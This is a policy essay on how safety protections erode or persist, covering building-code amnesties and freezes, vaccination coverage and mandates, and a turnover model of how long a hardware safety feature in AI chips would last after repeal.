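Two large earthquakes struck southern Turkey on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 53,000 people in the country. An official of the city planners' professional body estimated that up to 75,000 buildings in the affected region had received amnesties. It is hard to say how many deaths the amnesties caused, because many buildings with proper permits also collapsed.

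An amnesty also affects future construction. Suppose a builder can gain $30,000 by adding an illegal storey, with a 20% chance that the city will order its removal at a cost of $200,000. The expected loss is $40,000, so the storey is not worth adding. If the builder thinks there is a 50% chance of an amnesty before the order comes, the expected loss falls to $20,000 and the storey becomes profitable, even though the code and the number of inspectors have not changed. A city that expects amnesties would have to catch twice as many offenders to deter builders equally.

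Turkey had also weakened inspection by letting builders choose the private firms that inspected their work, which gave the firms a reason to find few problems. In 2019 the government began assigning firms at random.

### Sprinklers that never became compulsory

A home sprinkler system runs water pipes through the ceilings, and the heat of a fire opens the nearest outlet. In 2008, ICC members voted to require sprinklers in new houses, starting with the 2009 edition of the residential code. According to fire-safety groups, the death rate in reported fires is more than 80% lower in homes with sprinklers, although those homes also tend to be newer. Installing sprinklers in a new house typically cost a few thousand dollars.

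Home builders fought the sprinkler requirement state by state, arguing that smoke alarms already prevent most deaths for a fraction of the price. California and Maryland adopted it, but most states deleted it when they adopted the rest of the code, and many later forbade their cities from requiring sprinklers in new houses. Pennsylvania's requirement took effect in January 2011, and the legislature repealed it that April.

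Builders had not yet reorganised their work around sprinklers, so almost none of them had anything to lose from repeal. The sprinkler requirement would have benefited future occupants of houses not yet built. Fire chiefs and sprinkler installers spoke for them, but had less influence than an industry with members in every legislator's district. The builders' argument about smoke alarms has some merit, since a $20 alarm prevents many deaths. But an alarm works only while someone keeps it powered, and it cannot help a person who is unable to get out.

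### Freezing the code

In August 2023 North Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto and barred the state from updating key parts of its building code until 2031. Some of those parts date from 2009, according to WUNC's *North Carolina lawmakers override veto of bill that delays building code updates* (2023). The state home builders' association had pushed for the law, arguing that better windows, insulation and heating systems would make homes unaffordable. It had also objected to a proposal for inspectors to check that wall panels could withstand hurricane winds. The legislature also reorganised the council that writes the code and cut the governor's power to appoint its members.

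NRDC's *General Assembly Overrides Governor Cooper's Veto on House Bill 488* warned that, because of the freeze, the state would probably lose access to a FEMA grant programme that had given it $73.8 million in two rounds. This kind of incentive lasts only as long as the grant does. In April 2025 FEMA moved to end the programme for every state, and a group of states sued.

Hurricane Andrew had led Florida to adopt a stricter building code, but after Hurricane Helene hit North Carolina in September 2024, the state's main recovery law delayed its new code. The code was due on 1 July 2025. Construction Owners reports that the law, which the governor signed that March, put it off until 12 months after the state met two conditions. Ward and Smith's *House Bill 47 Delays Effective Date for North Carolina's New Building Code* points out that press coverage of the $524 million for the mountains had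 missed the delay. Contractors rebuilding thousands of homes understandably did not want to learn a new code at the same time, but those homes are the most likely to face the next flood.

California froze a newer code and allowed more exceptions. Its 2025 law bars new state and local building standards for homes from 1 October 2025 to 1 June 2031 (California Building Standards Commission, *AB 130 (Chapter 22, Statutes of 2025) and Impact on Process*, 2025). The 2025 edition of the state code still went ahead, according to CALBO, the association of California's building officials. The exceptions include wildfire protection and emergency health and safety standards (Holland & Knight, 2025).

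Connecticut followed in 2026 with a milder version, which the legislature passed unanimously. NAHB's *Connecticut Moves Toward 6-Year Building Code Cycle in Possible Trend* (2026) calls it a pause and suggests that other states might copy it. The official summary, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Revisions to the State Building Code* (2026), describes a weaker measure, under which officials no longer have to update the code between the 2024 and 2030 model editions. They must report on the effects of the longer cycle by January 2029, and the state can still make emergency changes.

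These laws carry different risks. A six-year cycle is not new, since Georgia already updates most of its codes that slowly. North Carolina's freeze worries safety advocates more because it keeps an already old code in place for more than seven years. If builders there complete 60,000 homes a year, they will finish about 440,000 during the freeze.

### How much a freeze saves

The case for freezing codes is that many people cannot afford a home, and each new edition can add to the price. *Government regulations add nearly $132K to cost of new home, builders say* (Betz, 2026) reports NAHB's estimate of the cost of all regulation, which includes much more than building codes. A freeze would also leave every existing requirement in place, so it would save only what the next edition or two would have added.

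Freezing the residential code may not save much. NAHB has priced each edition's changes since 2009, and Potter gives examples from its analysis of the 2015 edition. Larger footings in some cases and a new kind of duct seam each added a few hundred dollars, while other changes made houses cheaper. A freeze can also delay changes that lower costs. According to the National Institute of Building Sciences, the disaster provisions together have added only about 1% to construction costs, or $3,000 on a house that costs $300,000 to build.

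Energy codes cost more. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Analysis Finds Proposed International Building Codes Would Cost Americans* (2026) says the 2024 energy code could add up to $14,000 to the cost of a typical house, compared with the 2006 code. It puts the payback period at 11 years on average and 22 at the longest, and calls both unacceptable. Many states have already replaced the 2006 code with a later one, so house prices there already include part of that $14,000.

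The department's payback figures are also more favorable to the code than the department's language. At 6.2%, the mortgage rate that federal housing officials quoted this spring, a 30-year loan costs about $73 a year for each $1,000 borrowed. An improvement that pays back in 11 years saves about $91 a year for each $1,000 spent, so an average buyer with a mortgage comes out slightly ahead from the start. With a 22-year payback, the saving is only about $45 a year, and the buyer loses money. Some families also cannot borrow the extra money, whatever it would save them later.

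A better argument for slowing down is that code writers do not always test what they require. The Housing Affordability Institute's *Writing Better Building Codes* cites a Minnesota study of apartment blocks with a single staircase, which found that long-held assumptions did not match the data. The institute wants more evidence before a state adopts a change, which would mean judging requirements one at a time. A freeze instead holds back a $40 roof connection along with a $10,000 energy package, which accounts for most of the money at issue.

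### Federal housing rules in 2026

States set most construction rules, so the federal government influences construction mainly through money. In 2024 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) decided that new homes with mortgages they backed must meet the 2021 energy code. Fifteen states and the National Association of Home Builders sued. The statute let the agencies adopt a code this late only if it did not harm the availability or affordability of the homes. The Utah Attorney General's Office (2025) quoted the agencies' estimate that the rule would cut production of homes for Federal Housing Administration borrowers by 1.5%, or 0.2% of all the homes available to them.

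The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas threw out the rule in March 2026, in *State of Utah v. U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development*, and the agencies did not defend it further. HUD and USDA's *Rescission of Final Determination* (2026) withdrew the rule from 1 May and restored the earlier standard. Larsen (2026) reports that HUD now said the rule would have added $20,000 to $31,000 to the cost of a home, while NAHB, which had sued to stop it, estimated $9,600 to $21,400.

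The agencies had postponed the rule three times before it ended, so few builders can have spent much to meet it. Reinstating it may be harder than withdrawing it was. According to Pro Builder's *Court Ruling Vacates HUD and USDA Mandate of 2021 IECC*, the judge held that the statute lets the agencies update the 2006 code only once, which they did in 2015. Unless another court disagrees or Congress changes the law, a later administration cannot reissue the rule.

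The administration has also pressed the states and the ICC. In March President Trump signed the order *Removing Regulatory Barriers to Affordable Home Construction* (2026), which directs HUD to draw up advice for states and agencies to revise their grant rules to promote it. HUD's *State and Local Best Practices for Home Construction* advises against local additions to state codes unless they are needed for disaster recovery or resilience, or cut costs. It also recommends letting builders choose among certified private inspectors. Certification makes this safer than Turkey's old system, but the builder would still choose the inspector. The Energy Department has urged the ICC to leave out requirements such as wiring for electric cars.

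Congress has been more cautious. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became law on 11 July without the president's signature. Nutter's *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act Attempts to Pave the Way* says the act lets HUD fund trials of single-staircase apartment blocks, and that no energy standard for manufactured homes (factory-built houses that follow a federal code) will take effect until HUD adopts it. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Section-By-Section* (2026) adds that HUD will write guidelines for the single-staircase blocks. Trials are a better way to relax a fire rule than a general freeze, because they can show whether the second staircase made the buildings safer.

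### Why old buildings rarely have to catch up

Under grandfathering, owners of existing buildings must upgrade only when they make major alterations or change a building's use, and sometimes not even then. Most people consider this fair because the owners followed the rules at the time.

Building protection in from the start is cheaper than adding it later. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that strengthening existing buildings saves about $4 for each $1 spent, compared with $11 for building new ones to the latest code. Retrofits save less because contractors have to open finished walls and an old building has fewer years left to benefit. Many are still well worth doing.

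Retrofit orders face more political resistance than codes for new buildings. A stricter code for new houses raises costs for future buyers, who don't yet know it will affect them, while a retrofit order imposes costs on current owners, who vote, and may force their tenants out for months. After an earthquake in 1933, California stopped builders from putting up ordinary unreinforced brick buildings, but Los Angeles did not order the owners of about 8,000 existing ones to strengthen or demolish them until 1981. In 2015 the city ordered work on some 13,500 wooden apartment buildings with weak ground floors, giving owners seven years. It also ordered work on brittle concrete buildings but gave their owners 25 years, so some may still be unrepaired in the 2040s.

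HUD's 2026 advice to states would make such orders even rarer, because it recommends against applying new codes retroactively. HUD allows an exception for resilience in its advice on local additions, but not in this recommendation.

Paying owners avoids most of the opposition. Florida's grant programme for older homes gives $2 for each $1 an owner spends on stronger roofs, windows and doors, up to $10,000. Owners like it, and it doesn't need inspectors to look for violations. But legislators have to fund it again in each budget, and in 2024 applicants used up the money within weeks.

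## Keeping up a protection that must be renewed: vaccination

If Florida's legislators stop funding stronger roofs, the roofs the state has already paid for stay strong. Vaccination has to be renewed more often, because about 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, none with lasting immunity to measles.

### Eradicating a disease and eliminating it

Eradication means a disease no longer occurs naturally anywhere in the world, so people can stop protecting themselves against it. Elimination, the status the United States lost for measles in 2026, covers only one country or region. Where a disease has only been eliminated, people must keep vaccinating because travellers still bring it in.

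Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. It killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967, the last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, and protection no longer depended on clinics or parents' trust.

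Smallpox was a good candidate for eradication. It infected only people, so it could not persist in animals. Patients had an obvious rash and rarely infected anyone before it appeared, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around it. One dose of the vaccine was enough, and the freeze-dried version stayed potent for a month in tropical heat. Measles also infects only people, but a child can pass it on for about four days before the rash, and full protection takes two doses of a vaccine that needs refrigeration.

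Protection against smallpox still needs a little upkeep. Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, hold the last official stocks of the virus, and governments store vaccine in case it escapes. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail. If someone did the same with smallpox, most people under fifty would have no immunity, because countries stopped vaccinating the public as the disease was eradicated.

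### How many children need the vaccine

Epidemiologists write R0 for the number of people one case infects in a population where nobody is immune. Estimates for measles usually run from 12 to 18. If some people are immune, a case infects only R0 × (1 − share immune), and an outbreak shrinks when that number is below one. This happens when

share immune > 1 − 1/R0.

With an R0 of 15, the share is 93%. For smallpox, with an R0 of around 5, it was only about 80%.

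Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97% of people, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026), so making 93% of people immune takes about 96% coverage. The coverage needed would be 94.5% if R0 were 12 and 97% if it were 18. Health officials' target of 95% is near the lower end of that range.

A small fall in vaccination coverage does more damage than it seems to. If coverage drops from 95% to 90%, the share of children who can catch measles rises from about 8% to 13%, and the average case infects 1.9 people instead of 1.2. With 3.6 million American births a year, that drop adds 180,000 unvaccinated children a year, or 900,000 in five years. Coverage among American kindergarteners has actually fallen from 95.2% to 92.4%, which adds about 100,000 a year.

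By this arithmetic, measles should have spread slowly even at 95% coverage, yet the United States prevented sustained spread for 25 years. One reason is that health departments trace contacts and isolate patients, which lowers the number of people each case infects. Another is that outbreaks that are barely growing often die out by chance.

The formula assumes that people mix at random, but they don't. A national average can also meet the target while a town or a congregation is far below it. If nine schools have 98% coverage and a tenth of the same size has 68%, the average is 95%. But about a third of the children in the tenth school can catch measles, and one case there could infect about five of them. For this reason PAHO (2025) asks for 95% coverage "across all communities, without exception".

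### What keeps the system going

Every American state requires certain vaccines before a child starts school. For parents who are busy or have put off vaccination, the rule mostly works as a deadline, and these parents outnumber those who firmly object to vaccines. All states exempt children for medical reasons, and most also exempt those whose parents have religious objections.

The measles vaccine has to stay between 2 and 8°C from the factory to the clinic, in an unbroken series of refrigerators and cool boxes called the cold chain. A dose that got too warm looks the same as a good one, so many vials sent to poorer countries carry a label that darkens with heat. The label shows a nurse whether a dose has spoiled before she or he gives it to a child.

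Governments also buy much of the vaccine supply. A measles resurgence from 1989 to 1991 infected about 55,000 Americans, many of them poor children whose families had put off a vaccine they had to pay for. Congress then created the Vaccines for Children programme, which buys vaccines for about half of the country's children. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a group of outside experts, votes on which vaccines the programme covers, so its role is more than advisory.

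Combined vaccines reduce the number of times a parent has to agree. The MMR vaccine protects against measles, mumps and rubella in one injection. Rubella is usually mild in children but can severely harm an unborn baby, so few parents would make a special trip for it. But a scare about one component reduces protection against all three diseases.

Manufacturers need a reason to stay in the market, too. In the early 1980s American parents sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, saying it had caused brain damage. Several makers stopped selling it, and its price rose from cents to about $11 a dose, mostly to cover the cost of lawsuits. In 1986 Congress created a scheme that compensates people for recognised vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. Families must go through the scheme before suing a manufacturer. A tax of 75 cents for each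 disease a dose prevents, or $2.25 for an MMR injection, funds the scheme. The health secretary can change the table of recognised injuries by regulation, so a secretary who added common conditions could drain the fund without any repeal by Congress.

### Why support fades along with the disease

Before the first measles vaccine in 1963, the disease infected three to four million Americans a year and killed 400 to 500 of them, so parents knew what it looked like. In 2024 the country had fewer than 300 cases. The first MMR dose causes a seizure from fever in roughly one child in 3,000 to 4,000, or about 1,000 seizures a year among the nearly 3.4 million children who receive it. Almost all are harmless, but they frighten parents. An American parent in 2024 was more likely to hear of a child who had a seizure after the vaccine than of a child with measles.

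A parent who considered only their own child would vaccinate when

chance of catching measles × harm if caught > risk and trouble of vaccinating.

As more families vaccinate, the chance of catching measles falls towards zero, while the drawbacks of vaccinating stay the same. The mathematicians Chris Bauch and David Earn showed in 2004 that if all parents weighed only these two things for their own child, coverage would settle below the level needed to end the disease. In practice most parents follow their doctor's advice or do what their friends do, and many care about other people's children, or coverage would never have reached 95%. Still, the model explains why the last few percentage points are the hardest to hold. School rules help by making refusal harder, since an unvaccinated child may have to learn at home.

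Success had the opposite effect with leaded petrol. As fewer cars used it, refiners and filling stations had less reason to sell it, and the phase-out didn't depend on people remembering what lead poisoning looked like.

### Vaccine scares in Japan and Britain

In 1974 about 80% of Japanese children had the whooping-cough vaccine, and the country recorded 393 cases and no deaths. That winter two babies died within a day of their injections. The government suspended the vaccine, then brought it back for children aged two and over, although whooping cough kills mainly babies. Coverage of infants fell to about 10%. In 1979 Japan recorded some 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. News coverage may have led doctors to report more cases, but they are less likely to have missed 41 deaths in earlier years. Japan recovered after 1981, when it introduced a purified vaccine with milder side effects.

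The British scare started with a paper that Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in February 1998. It described 12 children and suggested that the MMR vaccine might be linked to bowel disease and autism. Wakefield had not disclosed that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine makers had been paying him. In England, uptake among two-year-olds fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008.

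*The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, and a Danish study of more than 650,000 children later found no added risk of autism. Uptake in England did not return to above 90% until about 2011. By then the children who had missed the vaccine were teenagers. Measles spread through the Swansea area of Wales in 2012 and 2013, with some 1,200 suspected cases, many in older children and teenagers. Children who miss a vaccine stay at risk after public opinion recovers, unless someone finds and vaccinates them. Welsh health workers did so during the outbreak and gave about 70,000 extra doses.

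Japan could offer worried parents a different vaccine, whereas British officials could only repeat that the existing one was safe. That may be why Japan's infant coverage recovered faster, though the return of whooping cough had also frightened Japanese parents.

### California ends personal-belief exemptions

California used to let parents refuse school vaccines because of personal beliefs, including religious ones. After a measles outbreak spread from Disneyland in December 2014, the legislature abolished that exemption in a 2015 law that took effect in July 2016. The share of kindergarteners with all their required vaccines rose from 90.4% in 2014–15 to 95.6% in 2016–17.

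The law accounts for only part of the improvement. Schools had been admitting about 7% of kindergarteners on condition that they finish their vaccines later, and when officials pressed schools to follow up, the figure fell to about 2%. Following up on these children, whose parents had never objected to vaccination, probably achieved more than removing the exemption did.

Some parents got around the law through medical exemptions, which rose from 0.2% of kindergarteners to 0.9% by 2018–19 as a few doctors signed large numbers of them, sometimes for a fee. This resembles the "delete" software that owners bought for diesel trucks, and the state went after the small number of suppliers, much as the Environmental Protection Agency had. A 2019 law had state officials review doctors who wrote five or more exemptions a year.

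### The argument over consent

Objectors argue that a person may refuse any medical treatment, and that this right means little if a child loses their place at school for using it. Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, makes the argument in religious terms, and the headline of CBS News' *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools* includes the phrase "Your body is a gift from God." Objectors add that every vaccine carries some risk, and that the state is asking healthy children to bear that risk partly to protect strangers.

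The usual argument for vaccine mandates is that an unvaccinated child can infect others who had no say, such as babies too young for the vaccine and children whose immune systems are weakened by cancer treatment. Young children cannot consent to being vaccinated or to going without, so the question is how far parents may choose for them. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a $5 fine on a Massachusetts man who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak, but it left room to excuse people whose health vaccination would endanger. Supporters of mandates also have a duty to the few children whom vaccines injure, which is the moral case for the compensation scheme.

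That answer is strong for measles and weaker for some other vaccines. Tetanus does not pass between people, so a tetanus mandate protects only the child who gets the vaccine. Hepatitis B rarely spreads in classrooms, although infected babies face a high risk of lifelong liver disease.

Another objection to compulsion is that Denmark and Sweden have reached high coverage without it. They have free clinics, national registers that show who has missed a dose, and a mostly trusting public. Britain also has free clinics and no compulsion, but its coverage has been below 95% for years, so voluntary programmes do not guarantee high coverage. Compulsion can also backfire. In a 2016 experiment, the psychologists Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm found that when one hypothetical vaccination was compulsory, people with negative views of vaccines were 39% less likely to accept a second, voluntary one.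 A choice in a laboratory game differs from a decision about a real child, but the result is a reason to try reminders and convenient clinics before penalties.

### The American schedule in court

The federal government recommends childhood vaccines, and states decide which ones schools require. The recommendations still matter because private insurance and the Vaccines for Children programme follow them. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the advisory committee and chose new ones. Until January 2026 the government recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases. It then cut the list to 11, keeping measles.

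The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, arguing that the government had ignored the procedures the law requires for such changes. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the new schedule, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports, and barred Kennedy's appointees from serving. President Trump responded with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

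On 6 October the government asked an appeals court to lift the block on Kennedy's appointees to the vaccine committee. Its lawyer argued that the committee cannot meet because a court might block any new members too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The judges had doubts about the order, and one could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

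A court order works well for a protection that persists by default, such as the national cap on refrigerants, but vaccination also needs people to make new decisions. The order that preserved the old vaccine schedule also stopped the committee from meeting, and until it can meet, it cannot add a new vaccine to the federal purchasing programme. Groups of states on both coasts began issuing their own recommendations in 2025, which gives doctors there other guidance to follow but leaves parents elsewhere with conflicting advice.

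### Florida's school requirements

In August 2026 Florida's health department proposed to stop requiring four vaccines for school: hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib (which prevents a form of meningitis) and pneumococcal disease (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). The first draft would also have let parents claim exemptions for moral or ethical beliefs and keep their children's records out of the state's vaccine database. By October the department had dropped the moral and ethical exemption (Sexton, 2026, *Exemption for moral, ethical beliefs zapped from DeSantis administration’s proposed vax rule*).

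Measles is not among the four. Diaz (2026) explains in *Florida Announces Potential Changes to School Vaccination Requirements* that the other vaccines stay compulsory because a state law names them, whereas the four appear only in a department rule. Likewise, the Environmental Protection Agency could loosen its own limits on supermarket refrigerants that year, but not the cap that Congress had written into law.

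Even the rule has been hard to change. Late in October the department paused its plan to remove school vaccine mandates after opponents filed a legal petition (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*).

The part of the draft about the database matters because officials use vaccination records to find schools with low coverage and to work out which children to keep at home during an outbreak. If enough parents withdrew their children's records, coverage could fall without anyone noticing until children caught measles.

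### Losing and regaining measles-free status

By 13 November 2026 the Americas had confirmed 58,213 measles cases and 82 deaths that year, 7 News Belize reports. In 2016 the region had become the first in the world to eliminate measles. It lost that status when the virus became established again in Venezuela and Brazil, regained it in 2024 and held it for about a year, according to Xinhua.

Canada is closer than the United States to restoring measles elimination. Its outbreak began in October 2024 and caused more than 6,400 cases, mostly among unvaccinated people, before the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Multi-jurisdictional Measles Outbreak is Over* (2026) announced its end on 19 October. Canada must go twelve months without the outbreak strain to regain its elimination status, so the earliest possible date is about August 2027. In CIDRAP's *Canada loses measles elimination status after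 record year of outbreaks* (2025), the researcher Bowdish blames a shortage of family doctors, lower public health funding and less outreach to religious and rural communities. Canada repealed no vaccination laws, and Ontario, which requires measles vaccination for school but lets parents opt out on grounds of conscience, still had more than 2,300 cases.

The United States had its worst measles year in 35 years, and officials disagree about how many people died. Contagion Live reports that states had counted 10 deaths by mid-November, seven of them in Pennsylvania, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed six. Kennedy asked the agency's director not to include the deaths states had reported, citing a lack of evidence that measles was involved. Pennsylvania counts anyone with confirmed measles who dies within 30 days of the first symptoms, unless something unrelated caused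 the death. A stricter definition is defensible, but an official responsible for vaccination has an interest in a low count, and the deaths remind parents why the vaccine exists. The agency is working with state epidemiologists on a common definition.

### Paying for vaccines in poorer countries

Gavi, an alliance of governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and charities, helps vaccinate more than half the world's children. Donors fund it in five-year rounds. In June 2025 they pledged more than $9 billion towards the $11.9 billion Gavi had requested for 2026 to 2030, and Kennedy said the United States would stop contributing. Congress approved a total of $600 million for the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, but the administration withheld it over safety concerns that Kennedy had raised without evidence. KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort* reports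 that the administration has since agreed to release the money.

A protection that needs yearly upkeep, as some AI safeguards will, is easy to undo by withholding money that Congress has approved, because this requires no vote. Releasing the money later does not fully repair the damage. Babies who missed a measles dose in 2025 need a health worker to find them again, and some will catch measles before that happens.

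At its July 2026 meeting, Gavi's board kept its goals of reaching 500 million children and preventing 8 to 9 million deaths in the current round (Gavi, 2026). Those goals look optimistic on a smaller budget.

Gavi's rules do reduce its dependence on any one donor. Each country it supports must pay part of the cost of its vaccines, and the share rises as the country gets richer, until its government pays for all of them. Indonesia used to receive money from Gavi and now contributes to it. The poorest countries pay only about 20 cents a dose, so a donor's budget cut can still leave them with fewer vaccines.

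## Calculating how fast a protection spreads and how fast it disappears

Every newborn has to be vaccinated, but a new car can come with a catalytic converter already fitted, so the share of cars with one rises as old cars are scrapped. One short formula gives the speed of that rise, and of the fall if carmakers stop fitting converters.

### The turnover formula

Suppose a town has 1,000 taxis. A new rule requires a seat-belt alarm in every taxi that joins the fleet but exempts those already on the road. Each year owners scrap 10% of the remaining old taxis, and the whole fleet grows by 5%. After one year, 900 old taxis remain in a fleet of 1,050, so 86% of taxis have no alarm. After two years, 810 remain in a fleet of about 1,100, or 73%.

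For any number of years, write g for the growth rate of the stock and d for the rate at which old units retire, and let both compound continuously. A stock of S units grows to S × e^(gt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. The number of old units falls to S × e^(−dt). Dividing the second by the first gives

unprotected share after t years = e^(−(g + d)t).

For the taxis, this gives 86% after one year and 74% after two, close to the hand count. Half the stock has the protection after 0.69/(g + d) years.

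Growth and retirement have the same effect on the share of taxis that are protected, because both bring in new, protected taxis. But only retirement reduces the number of unprotected taxis, since growth adds new taxis without removing old ones.

### Cars and buildings

Carlson and Burtraw put the life of a typical car at 15 years, which implies that about one car in 15 retires each year, so d is 6.7%. If the number of cars grows by 1% a year, g + d is 7.7%, and a rule for new cars takes nine years to reach half of all cars.

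A new building code spreads far more slowly. Suppose builders complete 12 homes a year for every 1,000 standing, some to replace demolished homes and the rest to house more people. Then g + d is 1.2%, and half the homes meet the new code after 58 years.

### How many AI chips there are and how long they last

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Because new chips do far more work than old ones, Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's rated speed with that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By that measure, Epoch AI also puts cumulative sales at about 20 million, more than half of them in 2025.

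Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. According to a November 2026 finding in its *AI chips*, total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace holds throughout 2026, the world will end the year with about 52 million H100-equivalents. Growing 2.6-fold each year corresponds to a continuous growth rate, g, of 0.96.

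People disagree much more about how long the chips last. The largest cloud companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts, but a critic cited in Fortune (2026) argues that the chips actually last a much shorter time. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) gives one estimate of three to five years before a chip stops being worth running and five to ten before it physically wears out. It also quotes a computer scientist who says about 9% of AI chips fail each year.

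That 9% is probably a misreading. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the figure to a Meta paper, which reported 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days of training a model on 16,384 H100s. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of the stoppages, or about nine a year per hundred chips. But most memory errors end with a restart, and the chip is used again. Operators of an American supercomputer with about a thousand AI chips had to replace fewer than 1% of them a year.

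The formula counts a chip as retired when nobody runs it any more, whether or not it is still profitable to run. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud service kept one chip available for nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's kept another for eight. These figures overstate the life of a typical unit, since many buyers got theirs years after the launch. Epoch AI assumes a life of three to six years. With a mean life of five years, d is 0.20.

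A safety function built into every new chip would therefore cover half the world's computing power after about seven months and 90% after two years. Chip lifetimes are disputed but make little difference, since coverage after two years would be 92% if chips lasted three years and 88% if they lasted eight. Slower growth would matter a bit more, with two-year coverage falling to 87% if the stock of computing power doubled only every ten months. If growth stopped altogether, it would be only 33%.

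These figures measure computing power. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so the number of chips grows more slowly than their total computing power, and only about 75% of individual chips would have the function after two years. The share of individual chips is the better measure for a safeguard meant to account for every chip.

### Running the formula backwards

Suppose the government repeals the rule and makers drop the feature at once. Every new unit is now unprotected, and the protected share shrinks at the rate at which the unprotected share shrank before:

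protected share t years after repeal = share at repeal × e^(−(g + d)t).

The table applies this to a rule that is in force for four years, the length of an American presidential term, and then absent for the next four.

| Stock | g + d | Time to reach half | Coverage after four years of the rule | Coverage four years after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 0.012 | 58 years | 4.7% | 4.5% |
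| Cars | 0.077 | 9 years | 26% | 19% |
| AI chips | 1.16 | 7 months | 99% | 1% |

A building code changes few buildings in four years, but if it is then repealed, nearly all of those changes remain four years later. A rule requiring a function in new AI chips would cover almost all chips in use within one presidential term, but if it were then repealed, almost none would have the function by the end of the next. Nearly half of the chips with the function would still be running, but new chips without it would vastly outnumber them.

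Makers may keep fitting a feature after the law stops requiring it. If they fit it to a share k of new units, coverage moves towards k instead of zero, at the same speed as before. For buildings, this hardly matters within a politician's lifetime. For AI chips, k almost entirely determines coverage, because within a couple of years the chips in use closely resemble those being made.

A protection for short-lived equipment therefore lasts only if manufacturers keep building it in and buyers keep requiring it. In the AI chip industry, both supply and buying are unusually concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, and chips designed by Nvidia supply over 66% of the computing power in use. Five buyers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. If only those five kept requiring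 a safety function after a repeal, coverage would settle at around 71%.

The same concentration would let a handful of executives end the protection. Removing a feature from a chip already in production may not be worth the trouble, but chip generations are short and designers start afresh with each one, so someone who wants the feature gone can wait for the next design. Epoch AI found that leading chips were used to train the largest models for a median of 3.9 years, measured from a chip's release to the publication of the last such model, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A supplier outside the main chain, such as Huawei, which accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, may never have included the feature.

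### Old chips that do more each year

A car built in 1970 pollutes about as much in its tenth year as in its first, or somewhat more. But an AI chip gets more useful with age, because programmers improve the software that runs on it. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first.

Better AI models add to that. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared what it costs to run models of equal ability over time and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. It found that better algorithms cut the computation needed about threefold a year. Retirement works in the other direction, removing about 18% of the old chips each year when d is 0.20. The combined output of the unprotected chips therefore changes each year by a factor of

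efficiency gain × e^(−d) = 3 × 0.82 ≈ 2.5.

Suppose a rule took effect in January 2027, when 52 million H100-equivalents lacked the safety function. Two years later, about 35 million of them would still be running. That is 20 times what OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Each of the 35 million would do nine times as much useful work as before, so together they would do about six times as much as when the rule began, even though coverage would have risen from zero to 90%.

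The share also doesn't show the effect of delay. A rule that started in January 2028 would still reach 90% coverage two years later, but it would leave 2.6 times as much unprotected computing power because unprotected chips would have been on sale for another year.

The gain for training is much less certain than the threefold gain for running models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls about sixfold a year, or ninefold among the most efficient models. An author at Epoch AI guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest figure. MIRI wants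 governments to be able to halt AI development, and faster progress would make that more urgent. Even with a twofold gain, the output of the old chips would grow about 1.6-fold a year, and with a tenfold gain it would grow eightfold.

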